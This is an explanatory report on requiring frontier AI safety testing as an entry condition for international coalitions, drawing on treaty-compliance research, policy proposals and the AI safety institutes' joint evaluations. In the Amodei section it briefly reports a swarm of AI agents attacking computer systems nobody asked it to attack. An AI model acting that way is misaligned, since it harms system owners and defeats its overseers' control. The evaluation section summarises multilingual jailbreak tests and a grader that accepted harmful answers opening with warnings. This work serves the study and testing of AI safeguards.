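# Safety testing commitments as conditions for joining international AI coalitions

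## What an entry term is and what testing conditions ask of a state

An international AI coalition is a group of states that cooperate on advanced artificial intelligence and decide which other states to admit. An entry term is something a state must do, or promise to do, before the members admit it. Since 2024, several proposals have included an entry term on safety testing, under which a state could join only if it made sure that the most capable AI models were tested for dangers before their public release.

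A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Lawmakers often identify one by the computing power used to train it. A host state is a state with legal authority over a company that develops frontier models. There are few host states, and the United States is by far the most important.

### What membership offers

The most tangible benefit a coalition can offer is access to chips. Training and running a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised processors, and few countries make them. The lawyer O'Keefe (2024) wrote in *Chips for Peace* that the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 per cent of the supply chain's value. O'Keefe proposed that these countries use their position to build a coalition whose members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with states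 that would otherwise miss out, and keeping chips and large-scale cloud computing from states that stayed outside. A later proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would bar a state from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified its system for regulating frontier AI.

The United States has tried something similar. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the US "diffusion rule" on AI exports was meant to give other governments a reason to adopt American technology standards and protections in return for American chips. The government has since dropped the rule. Pax Silica, a US-led coalition that Israel and Qatar both joined within 48 hours in January 2026, aims to secure the AI supply chain, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*.

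Besides chips, a coalition could give its members early or cheap access to the models themselves. O'Keefe's list of benefits also includes help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity and cash. The coalition could share members' knowledge of accidents, attacks and test results. It could also give them a say over standards, which may matter a good deal to a country that will use frontier models without building one. Under O'Keefe's proposal, members would negotiate common standards and then write them into their own law.

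One reason not to offer these benefits to every state is that a lax member can undermine the arrangement for the others by loosening its rules to attract capital and talent. O'Keefe also worried that a state might join, collect its share of computing power or model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), and then leave with them. A coalition has more leverage over an applicant than over a member that already has the hardware in its data centres, so there is a case for requiring testing commitments before admission.

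### Selecting states and changing them

An entry term can pick out states that would have behaved well anyway (screening) or get states to do something they would not otherwise have done (inducement). The two look the same from outside. Suppose a coalition requires every applicant to run a government body for testing AI. Britain has had one since November 2023, so the requirement would change nothing there. Another applicant might set one up only to get in, and both states would give the same answer on the application.

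Political scientists have debated this problem in treaties for decades. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, challenged colleagues who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little need for punishment. They compared these colleagues to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Her district has cut rehearsals by three quarters, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than those in the next district, so she concludes that rehearsal is a waste of money. She has not noticed that her orchestras now play easier pieces. States can likewise choose treaties that are easy to keep. We therefore need to know a treaty's depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it, because we learn very little from even perfect compliance with a shallow treaty.

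Depth has a price, and they work it out for a pair of states that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent if they had no agreement. Let G be what a state gains by cheating for one period, L what it loses in each period of retaliation, and δ the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. With T periods of retaliation the treaty holds as long as

G ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, G grows faster than L, so the threatened retaliation has to last longer. With δ at 0.95, two periods of retaliation are enough to support a cut of 5 per cent. Even endless retaliation raises the bracket only to 19 and supports a cut of at most 37.19 per cent. These figures are specific to the tariff example, but the logic also applies to AI. A coalition that asks for a lot must be able to take away something worth at least as much as a member would gain by cheating.

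In one of their cases, an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea from 1954 to 1978, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. Negotiators then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and let port authorities detain or turn away ships without the certificate, which cost an operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, because inspectors could see the tanks and ships needed access to ports. Testing conditions that require a state to have a law, an institute or a budget resemble the tank rule, and a coalition will find them much easier to check than conditions that require models to be tested properly, which resemble the discharge limit.

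The statistical evidence on screening comes from a study of International Monetary Fund (IMF) rules. States that accept Article VIII of the IMF's treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) examined up to 133 member states from 1967 to 1997. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signature. Other things equal, states about to sign behaved no differently from states that already had. Von Stein concluded that the legal commitment did little to constrain states, apart from the factors that led them to make it.

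Beth Simmons, whose data von Stein had used, disagreed. Her earlier work had estimated that signing made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, and von Stein's method reduced that to about 13. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that the new estimator was statistically inconsistent, and that matching signatories with otherwise similar non-signatories gave an effect close to the original one. They also argued that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them, which seems right whatever one thinks of the statistics. Only a government that intends to comply will accept the political difficulties of ratifying, and once it has ratified, it has a reputation to protect when compliance becomes awkward. Good behaviour before signature may even result from the treaty, if the state was preparing to sign.

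An entry term is built on that last possibility. The IMF had something close to one, since it generally discouraged members from accepting Article VIII until they had removed their restrictions. But it didn't reward members for accepting or penalize them for staying out. An AI coalition that distributed chips would offer a much larger reward, which would probably induce more states to change their practices. It would probably also attract more applicants who comply only on paper to get the chips, so the coalition would have to check more carefully what they were actually doing.

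### Depth against breadth

If deep agreements need strong enforcement and most states dislike being subject to it, a coalition may have to choose between asking a lot of a few states and asking little of many. Downs and colleagues discuss admitting only states that will seldom need to break the rules. The members lose whatever the excluded states would have contributed, but they can set a higher standard among themselves and enforce it. This might explain why many deeply cooperative regimes are small and why large ones tend to be shallow. Downs and colleagues said they did not know whether the trade-off is real.

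What a testing coalition loses by excluding a state depends heavily on whether that state hosts a frontier AI developer. If it doesn't, the coalition gives up a market and some legitimacy. If it does, the state's models may go untested and still reach users everywhere. O'Keefe proposes denying hardware to outsiders, which works on a state that buys its chips from members. O'Keefe also puts the United States and its allies at the core of the coalition because of their control over the supply chain. Denying hardware has no force against the United States, whose companies design the chips, so the threat of exclusion has the least effect on the state with the most to test.

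### From training to release

A state could require testing at different stages of a model's development. Training may take months, during which the developer can test unfinished versions and stop the run. When training ends, the company's own staff usually start using the model, and people outside may not know it exists. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this period, even though a model can cause harm before release, for instance if it escapes control or somebody steals its weights.

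Pre-deployment testing means testing a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before its release. To test for dangerous capabilities, testers may try to find out whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. To test the safeguards, they may try to get the model to answer requests it is supposed to refuse. The developer's own staff do much of this work, but the developer may also give access to a third-party evaluator or an AI safety institute. A third-party evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, and the term is used here whatever the body's current official name.

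The developer next decides whether to release the model. Most large developers have a frontier safety framework to guide this decision, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer can always stop the release at this point. A third-party evaluator or an institute can only object, unless a contract or statute gives it more power. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework the White House completed in August 2026 is voluntary, so even the newest US scheme leaves the choice with the company.

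A host state may still have strong powers over a model after its release. Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model, with some safeguards removed from Mythos 5 for vetted users in cyber-defence. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control order on national security grounds, and Anthropic had to disable both products for all users (Nordqvist, 2026, *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*). Two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and more than 100 companies and institutions were due to get access. The department has not publicly explained how it chose them. By 1 July it had lifted the controls altogether (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic had meanwhile worked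 with regulators and added a classifier, a filter that blocks attempts to exploit software flaws (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

So a host state without a compulsory testing scheme was able to switch a model off for users in every country and decide who got it back first. Other states can, at most, keep a model off their own markets. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall the model, so a test can stop its spread only if it happens before release.

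### Three testing conditions

The proposals differ in which part of this process they would make a state responsible for. The most demanding condition is a testing law. The state would have to require every frontier developer in its territory to test models before release, and give an authority the power to act on the results. In O'Keefe's version, the coalition would leave models without dangerous capabilities to domestic policy, while models with them could be released only under clear rules, and perhaps not at all. Experts from a central organisation would check on each state, and members would also assess one another, as they do in the International Atomic Energy Agency and in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. A state that failed could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. Support for compulsory testing now extends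 well beyond researchers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for it in September 2026, along with a possible international oversight body.

A coalition could instead require a state to participate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government institutes work on common testing methods. This condition places obligations on a government body, not on companies. The state has to maintain an institute with enough staff and money to take part, and the institute has to do its share of the joint work. The Network's other members are well placed to judge whether it does, since they would notice its absence. Any penalty beyond embarrassment would have to come from the coalition, which could suspend a state that stopped contributing.

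The remaining condition builds on promises companies have already made. Sixteen companies undertook in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and a coalition could require each host state to make its developers follow theirs. A regulator or third-party evaluator would compare a company's conduct with its framework. The government would hold the company responsible for any breach, and the coalition would hold the government responsible if it failed to act. The weak point is that each company writes its own framework and can change it.

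These conditions differ in depth, in Downs and colleagues' sense, and the depth of each also depends on the applicant. For a host state with no compulsory testing, a testing law is a large departure from current practice. For a state that already pays for an institute, participation in the Network is hardly a departure. A testing law would also demand little of a state with no frontier developer, because it would apply to nobody there.

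### The Bletchley statement and later summits

Governments first accepted a role in testing on 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also took part, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

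The governments recognised an increasing role for themselves in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models developed in their countries. The tests were to cover capabilities that could harm national security, public safety or society, and take place before and after deployment. Governments planned to invest in their own ability to test, work towards shared methods, and share results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as its contribution, whose first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models. The participants also meant to help developing countries gain testing skills.

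This assigned the job to the host state, as the later proposals also do. The obligation was very light. External evaluation was to follow local law, which in most places did not require it, and governments would invest "depending on their circumstances". There were to be no checks on compliance and no penalties for a government that did nothing. A participant could have complied fully without changing its plans, though Britain, at least, did build something.

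The later meetings, in order:

- May 2024, Seoul: 27 states and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.
- February 2025, Paris: the AI Action Summit gave frontier risk much less room.
- February 2026, New Delhi: India hosted the next summit in the series.
- November 2026, Paris: at a separate meeting nine governments, the United States not among them, and nine companies backed a common evaluation framework and independent testing under national authorities, in a text that appears both as the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA objected that it lacks teeth, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

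## The case for requiring mandatory testing before admission

No government at these meetings stood to lose anything by failing to test. Supporters of a mandatory condition want each state to pass a law requiring its developers to test frontier models before release, and only then to receive chips, models or trading rights from the coalition.

### Why the law should come first

Because models cross borders easily, strict rules at home offer little protection against models developed under the laxest state's rules. They may even make things worse if a developer responds by moving its training to a country with no rules. But such a country would need a great many chips, which it will struggle to get if coalition members sell them only to states with a testing law.

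Developers who comply also need protection from rivals who skip the tests. Testing costs some money, but the delay probably costs more. If two companies finish similar models on the same day and one must wait ten weeks for an outside evaluation, the other can spend those weeks signing up customers. A national law removes this problem between domestic rivals but not with foreign ones, whose governments can see the advantage of not requiring tests. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) warned in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that competition between states could become a race to the bottom in this way. A minimum standard that all members enforce would at least end the race among them.

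Some governments care little about biological weapons or runaway AI but want the AI chips that a coalition can offer. The coalition can give them a reason to pass a law requiring safety tests, provided it demands the law before supplying the chips. A law is better than a promise because anyone can read it, and because it still binds companies after the ministers who wanted the chips have left office.

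Some evidence suggests that trade penalties work. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. They also note that 76 per cent of countries complied with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Von Stein's doubt about the IMF applies here too, since governments may attach trade penalties mainly to treaties they already want to keep.

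### Certifying states

Three months before Britain launched its institute, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO), and their design is still one of the most detailed. The IAIO would certify states after examining their regulators and the laws behind them. Each national regulator would supervise the companies and models in its own territory.

To earn a certificate, a state would have to write the international standards into its statutes and show that it could reliably enforce them. Enforcement is much harder to judge from outside than a statute, so the IAIO would probably also assess whether the system achieved a defined set of results. As an example of what the standards might contain, Trager and colleagues sketched three licences:

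- **For each frontier model**, above a threshold such as 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Before training, the company would tell the regulator about its methods, data and hardware. The company or a third party would evaluate the model's risks, and the regulator would control access to the finished model.
- **For each company** that trains on a large scale. It would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had obeyed the rules in the past.
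- **For each large data centre**, perhaps one with more than 1,000 AI chips. The operator would account for its chips, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse to serve anyone without a licence.

The model licence allows a company to do its own evaluation, so a state could earn a certificate without any independent testing. A coalition that wanted outside testers would have to require them in the standard.

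Trade restrictions would make the certificate worth having. Certified states would refuse imports made with any AI from an uncertified state. A company that designed a car's brakes with a model trained in an uncertified country, for example, could not sell that car in a certified one. Certified states would also withhold chips, models and other inputs from uncertified ones. Governments could still refuse export licences to certified states for other reasons.

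Trager and colleagues also considered making the import and export bans part of the standard, so that a state could be certified only if it wrote them into its own law. Under most agreements, punishing a violator takes political will, and each member would prefer that another did it. If every member's law already contained the bans, punishment would happen by default, and members would have to act together to avoid it. This version would be harder to launch, and it would be brittle because the departure of a few large markets could lead others to drop the requirement.

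The import ban looks like the weakest part, because a customs officer would probably struggle to establish which AI model designed a car's brakes. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export-control systems to adapt. They are more confident about the law, arguing that world trade rules permit restrictions for safety or national security if they are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism.

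The certificate admits a state to a market rather than a club, and a state could apply whatever its politics. Trager and colleagues discuss a club of aligned countries as an alternative that would be quicker to set up but would have less legitimacy with countries outside it. They also suggest that a small group could start and then expand, partly because its existence might help wider negotiations.

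### Chips, inspectors and the power to pause

Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University focuses more on hardware in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Chips are easier to stop at a border than software, and few companies make them. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the dual-use goods covered by nuclear export controls. Belfield would first register every advanced chip under a unique identity, then track who holds it and carry out random audits, and then add security features to the chip itself. A ban on imports by uncertified states would come only in the last phase.

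A certified regime would include what Belfield calls a release gate. A regulator would use independent tests to decide whether a company could deploy a high-risk model, and could order more tests or stronger safeguards. The company would also assess the risks before training began. The international agency would monitor companies and data centres and might send its own inspectors. It would therefore examine activity within a country more closely than Trager and colleagues' IAIO would, though Belfield regards this as a difference of degree.

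The chip agreement depends on frontier training continuing to need huge concentrations of hardware. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, removed that need. The agreement also works best on a country that still needs to buy chips. A state that filled its data centres before applying would lose future supplies if it failed certification, but it could keep using the chips it already had.

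*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. Above a threshold of training compute, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Trager and colleagues leave that decision to the national regulator, which may be reluctant to stop the country's most valuable company. The treaty avoids this problem, but governments would have to accept that an international body could halt a domestic training run. States would take on these duties by joining, so the treaty is closer to a strong promise than to a condition they must meet before admission.

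All these schemes need a training compute threshold, and Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements put it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Governments have set theirs at 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in President Biden's executive order. By Belfield's figures, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. The lowest proposed threshold would therefore have covered GPT-2, which nobody now thinks dangerous, while the executive order's threshold would have missed GPT-4.

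### Amodei's coalition

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that transparency rules were no longer enough and that the United States should regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

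Anthropic published a legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, alongside the essay. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary with the same title as the essay, the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The summary describes milder outside testing than the essay does. The developer would test its own model, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of those tests and the company's risk reports. A coalition that adopted "Anthropic's standard" would have to specify which version it meant.

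Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. He describes it as an international version of his domestic policies, combined with control of the supply chain. It would start with democracies that already share the coalition's values and later admit countries "prepared to meet the coalition's standards".

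Amodei lists coordinated testing among the coalition's "principles and operating goals", but he never writes that a state must have a testing law before it can join. His case for coordination is practical: companies could comply with compatible standards, and regulators could learn from each other. His language is firmer on political repression, where members "should have to" reject AI-powered tyranny and must have safeguards for civil liberties. Testing is therefore a goal for founding members, but it could become an entry condition for later applicants, who would have to meet the coalition's standards. Those standards would naturally include the testing he wants at home, so a founder could join with voluntary testing and then demand a testing law from the next applicant. However, Amodei does not define the standards, and he insists that each nation would keep full authority over its own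 affairs.

By September Amodei also wanted developers to slow down, because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei wanted companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

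The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned this into an outline for legislation, with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI development from becoming fully automated, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. If a coalition took its standards from this outline, a state that had copied the June proposal would no longer qualify, because the June rules deal mainly with finished models and the later ones extend to how a company trains them. Amodei also restated his support for working with China on safety while keeping export controls. China could then cooperate on safety without gaining access to export-controlled chips, which weakens the link between cooperation and membership.

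The essay proposed a federal minimum that American states could exceed, and said compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points but considered even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". Others disliked the plan for different reasons, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic.

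### An evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, published on 2 June 2026, eight days before Anthropic's, would also make testing before release compulsory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI safety institute, would do the testing. But Khan's (2026) line-by-line commentary in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explains that CAISI could not block a release, and that if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the results. The requirement would therefore have force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every release.

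There are reasons to withhold a veto. Companies would have good reason to lobby an official who could stop a product worth billions, and a government could use the power against a company it dislikes, which is why Amodei wants to confine it. OpenAI's blueprint relies instead on publicity, annual audits and liability for severe harm. Khan doubts that these measures are ready to replace a veto. The audits would check whether a company had followed its own framework, the blueprint does not define "severe risk", and it covers liability in a single principle that legislators would still have to turn into a workable standard.

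A coalition's entry term must specify whether an authority can stop the release of a model that fails its test. If the term only required states to mandate testing before release, a law following OpenAI's approach and one following Anthropic's would both satisfy it, even though the law following OpenAI's approach would let a developer release a model that had just failed. To provide the protection that supporters of mandatory testing want, the term would have to require that an authority can stop a release and that a missed deadline does not count as approval.

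G7 leaders heard about these ideas at a closed lunch in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. Canada supported the coalition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum on testing. The lunch produced no binding commitments, so no state has yet had to decide whether to pass a testing law in order to join such a coalition.

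### A state applies

Tarvia, an invented country, has one frontier developer and no testing law. It applies to join a coalition that issues certificates, as Trager and colleagues suggest, and has adopted Amodei's list of four risks and the blocking power he proposes.

Tarvia's parliament must first pass a statute requiring any company that plans to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP to notify a regulator, let a third party test the finished model for the four risks, and wait for a decision. The statute must also assign the burden of proof, and Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about who should bear it. One researcher, Righetti, assumes that governments will need to show a model is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Miotti and Wasil would make developers provide positive evidence of safety. The choice determines what happens after an inconclusive test,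 since the release goes ahead if the burden is on the regulator, but more tests are needed if it is on the developer.

Parliament then changes the trade law. Tarvian companies may no longer export chips or models to uncertified countries, or import products made with AI from those countries. An uncertified neighbour that buys cloud computing from Tarvia complains loudly.

Besides statutes, the coalition's assessors ask for the regulator's budget and staff list, evidence of its right to enter data centres, a count of the country's AI chips and, preferably, a case the regulator has completed. Tarvia has no completed case, so the coalition waits while the regulator reviews the developer's next model. The testers find that it gives a novice real help in making a virus. The regulator refuses permission, the company adds safeguards, and a second round of tests goes well. The release slips by two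 months, and the company loses a large contract to a foreign rival. The case strengthens Tarvia's application because it shows that the regulator will act against the country's own developer. If parliament had given the regulator a 30-day deadline on OpenAI's model, the company could have released the original version on day 31.

Once Tarvia gets its certificate, it can buy chips, its companies can sell to every member, and it has some assurance about the models it receives from other members. It has given up part of its trade and the freedom to attract developers with lax rules. In practice, it has also given up the freedom to repeal the law, since it would then lose the certificate.

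Whether this is a good bargain depends heavily on who else has joined. Let V be the yearly value to Tarvia of trade that involves AI, and s the share of that trade it does with members. K is the yearly value of the chips, and C the yearly cost of testing, including delays. If Tarvia stays out, members stop trading with it and it keeps (1 − s)V. If it joins, it keeps sV, gains K and pays C. Leaving safety aside, joining pays when

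K + (2s − 1)V > C.

Suppose V is $10 billion and C is $1 billion. If members account for 70 per cent of the trade, Tarvia gains $4 billion from trade alone and should join even without the chips. If they account for 40 per cent, it loses $2 billion, and the chips must be worth more than $3 billion a year to cover that loss and the cost of testing. The calculation is crude, since companies that lose one market can often find another. But it suggests that early members need a generous offer of chips and later ones much less, and that a coalition without large markets will find it hard to grow.

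### Is it worth it for the largest host state?

K is roughly zero for the United States because a coalition could not cut it off from chips. K may be negative, because American chip designers would lose the customers whom the coalition excludes. The US government would gain mainly from other countries' laws, which would bind foreign competitors of American developers and make dangerous models from abroad less likely. American companies would also face fewer incompatible sets of tests.

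Those gains may well be enough to persuade a government that already plans to require testing, because it will bear most of the cost whether it joins or not, but they are unlikely to persuade one that has no such plans. The bargain is much more persuasive to a smaller host state like Tarvia, which has a developer worth supervising and has to import its hardware. The case for making mandatory testing a condition of entry is therefore strong once the United States has a testing law, but much weaker if the condition is meant to bring that law about.

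Testing also puts secrets at risk in any host state. Testers and inspectors may learn how a company trains its models, and Trager and colleagues report a belief that states used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to pick up nuclear secrets. This is a large part of why their proposed IAIO would not deal with most companies directly. It would review the national regulator's work without seeing the model.

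### Who certifies the certifier?

The firewall protects secrets but limits what the certifier can know. To set a sensible compute threshold, for example, the IAIO would need to know how efficient the best training methods have become, and the states that host the leading companies will not always want to tell it. Trager and colleagues suggest confidential briefings, like those that intelligence services give the IAEA. Failing that, the IAIO might consider a standard that a leading state recommends without explaining why it is necessary, but it would then be certifying other countries against a rule without being able to check that the rule was needed.

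Leading states would probably also have a strong position on the board. The IAEA guarantees board seats to the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues think a similar rule might persuade the leading AI states to take part. But the rule would also put those states in charge of the body that certifies them. A coalition could bar each state from voting on its own certificate and give the assessment to a permanent staff that does not answer to individual governments. Trager and colleagues note that an independent secretariat seems to make international organisations more credible and effective. Even so, the staff would find it awkward to fail a country that supplies all the other members with chips.

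Testers within each country pose a similar problem. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods together with the companies it measures, and Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is permanently open to influence from whoever knows the most. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was leading the race when he proposed to slow it. Amodei's proposal may still be right, but his company's lead is a good reason for governments to write the standard themselves. Khan adds that with only about five frontier developers, a government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. If a coalition did allow private testers, it could at least bar developers from choosing them or paying them directly.

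## The case for using the network of AI safety institutes as the way in

A lower entry condition would require a state only to set up an AI safety institute and join the Network. A government that cannot get a testing law through parliament may still be able to hire a few dozen engineers for an institute. Legal duties would come later, once governments had agreed on how to test a model and had some reason to trust one another's results. The United States could accept this condition without passing a law, since it already has an institute and helped found the Network.

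### Methods before laws

A law that requires safety tests works only if the tests are good, and governments do not yet agree on what the tests should be. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), pointed to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, which calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems without technically defining either word. If the institutes first agreed on definitions and methods, regulators could measure models the same way, and each government could still decide how strict to be. Companies would not have to prove a model safe by a different method in each jurisdiction.

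Working together also saves money and spreads knowledge. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, argued that if institutes shared some of their results, all of them could follow the risks even when only a few had access to the models. They also cautioned that a developer may be less willing to let one institute test its model voluntarily if the results will go to nine others, and that governments may not want to share findings that touch on national security. Institutes would have to earn the trust of both, and joint work on less sensitive tests is a plausible way to start.

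CSIS compared the institutes to the American road safety agency. Most carmakers willingly take part in that agency's crash tests because buyers look for its star ratings. The comparison somewhat overstates the incentive for AI companies, because car buyers want to protect themselves, whereas most victims of a model that helped someone make a virus would not be its customers. The market will probably reward tests of reliability more than tests for dangerous capabilities.

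### Ten members and no admissions procedure

The Network grew out of a statement that governments signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but take part only through the EU. Kenya had not signed, but the US secretaries of commerce and state announced its membership in September 2024.

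No published criteria explained why Kenya was included and Italy was not. Just before the first meeting, Adan and colleagues observed that the Network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible, or for making any other decision. They saw it as a gathering of institutions that was not yet an institution itself. They suggested tiers, with full voting rights for countries that had an established institute or an equivalent body, a lesser status for countries just starting out, and observer seats for companies, universities and others. The American standards organisation ANSI, in *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), called the ten "initial members", but the list was still the same in 2026, so there has been no later admission to show what joining requires.

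The members' obligations are just as limited. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and help for other countries to take part. The members wrote "we plan to" for each area and qualified each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". They would work within their existing mandates, so domestic law still determines what an institute may do. They did not promise to test any particular model, share any particular result, spend any particular sum or take part in any joint exercise.

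### Three joint tests

Members have nevertheless run tests together. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. One covered school mathematics, one covered reading comprehension and included some unanswerable questions, and one, which only the Americans ran, tested ability in fourteen languages. The teams knew that at least the first two were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones, but this hardly mattered because they wanted to compare the testers.

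On the mathematics questions, Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9 per cent, while the British team scored it at 94.8 and the American team at 96.4. All three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's answers and the way their software picked out the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

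The teams deliberately used different prompts to test reading comprehension. The American team spent extra time writing detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's. If the pass mark had been 80, the same model would have passed the American test and failed the other two.

The second exercise, led by Singapore and Japan and published at the Paris summit in February 2025, tested whether models' safeguards still work in languages other than English. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its safeguards), and Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with them. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Japan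 and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Another AI model graded the answers, and people at each institute checked the grades in their own languages.

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The models did slightly better in English overall but worse on privacy. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The automated grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones. In these disagreements, the grader had often accepted an answer that opened with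 a warning and then helped with the harmful request.

Besides translation, differences in national law caused difficulty. Canada's reviewers found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked as a test under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016. A coalition that wanted one test for all its members would run into many cases like this for ordinary crimes, though presumably fewer for biological weapons.

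Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand, running Mistral Large on a public set of hacking tasks and, for 130,000 samples, on a French benchmark. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned in its summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), that readers should not take any of the results as a sign that a system was unsafe or fit for release.

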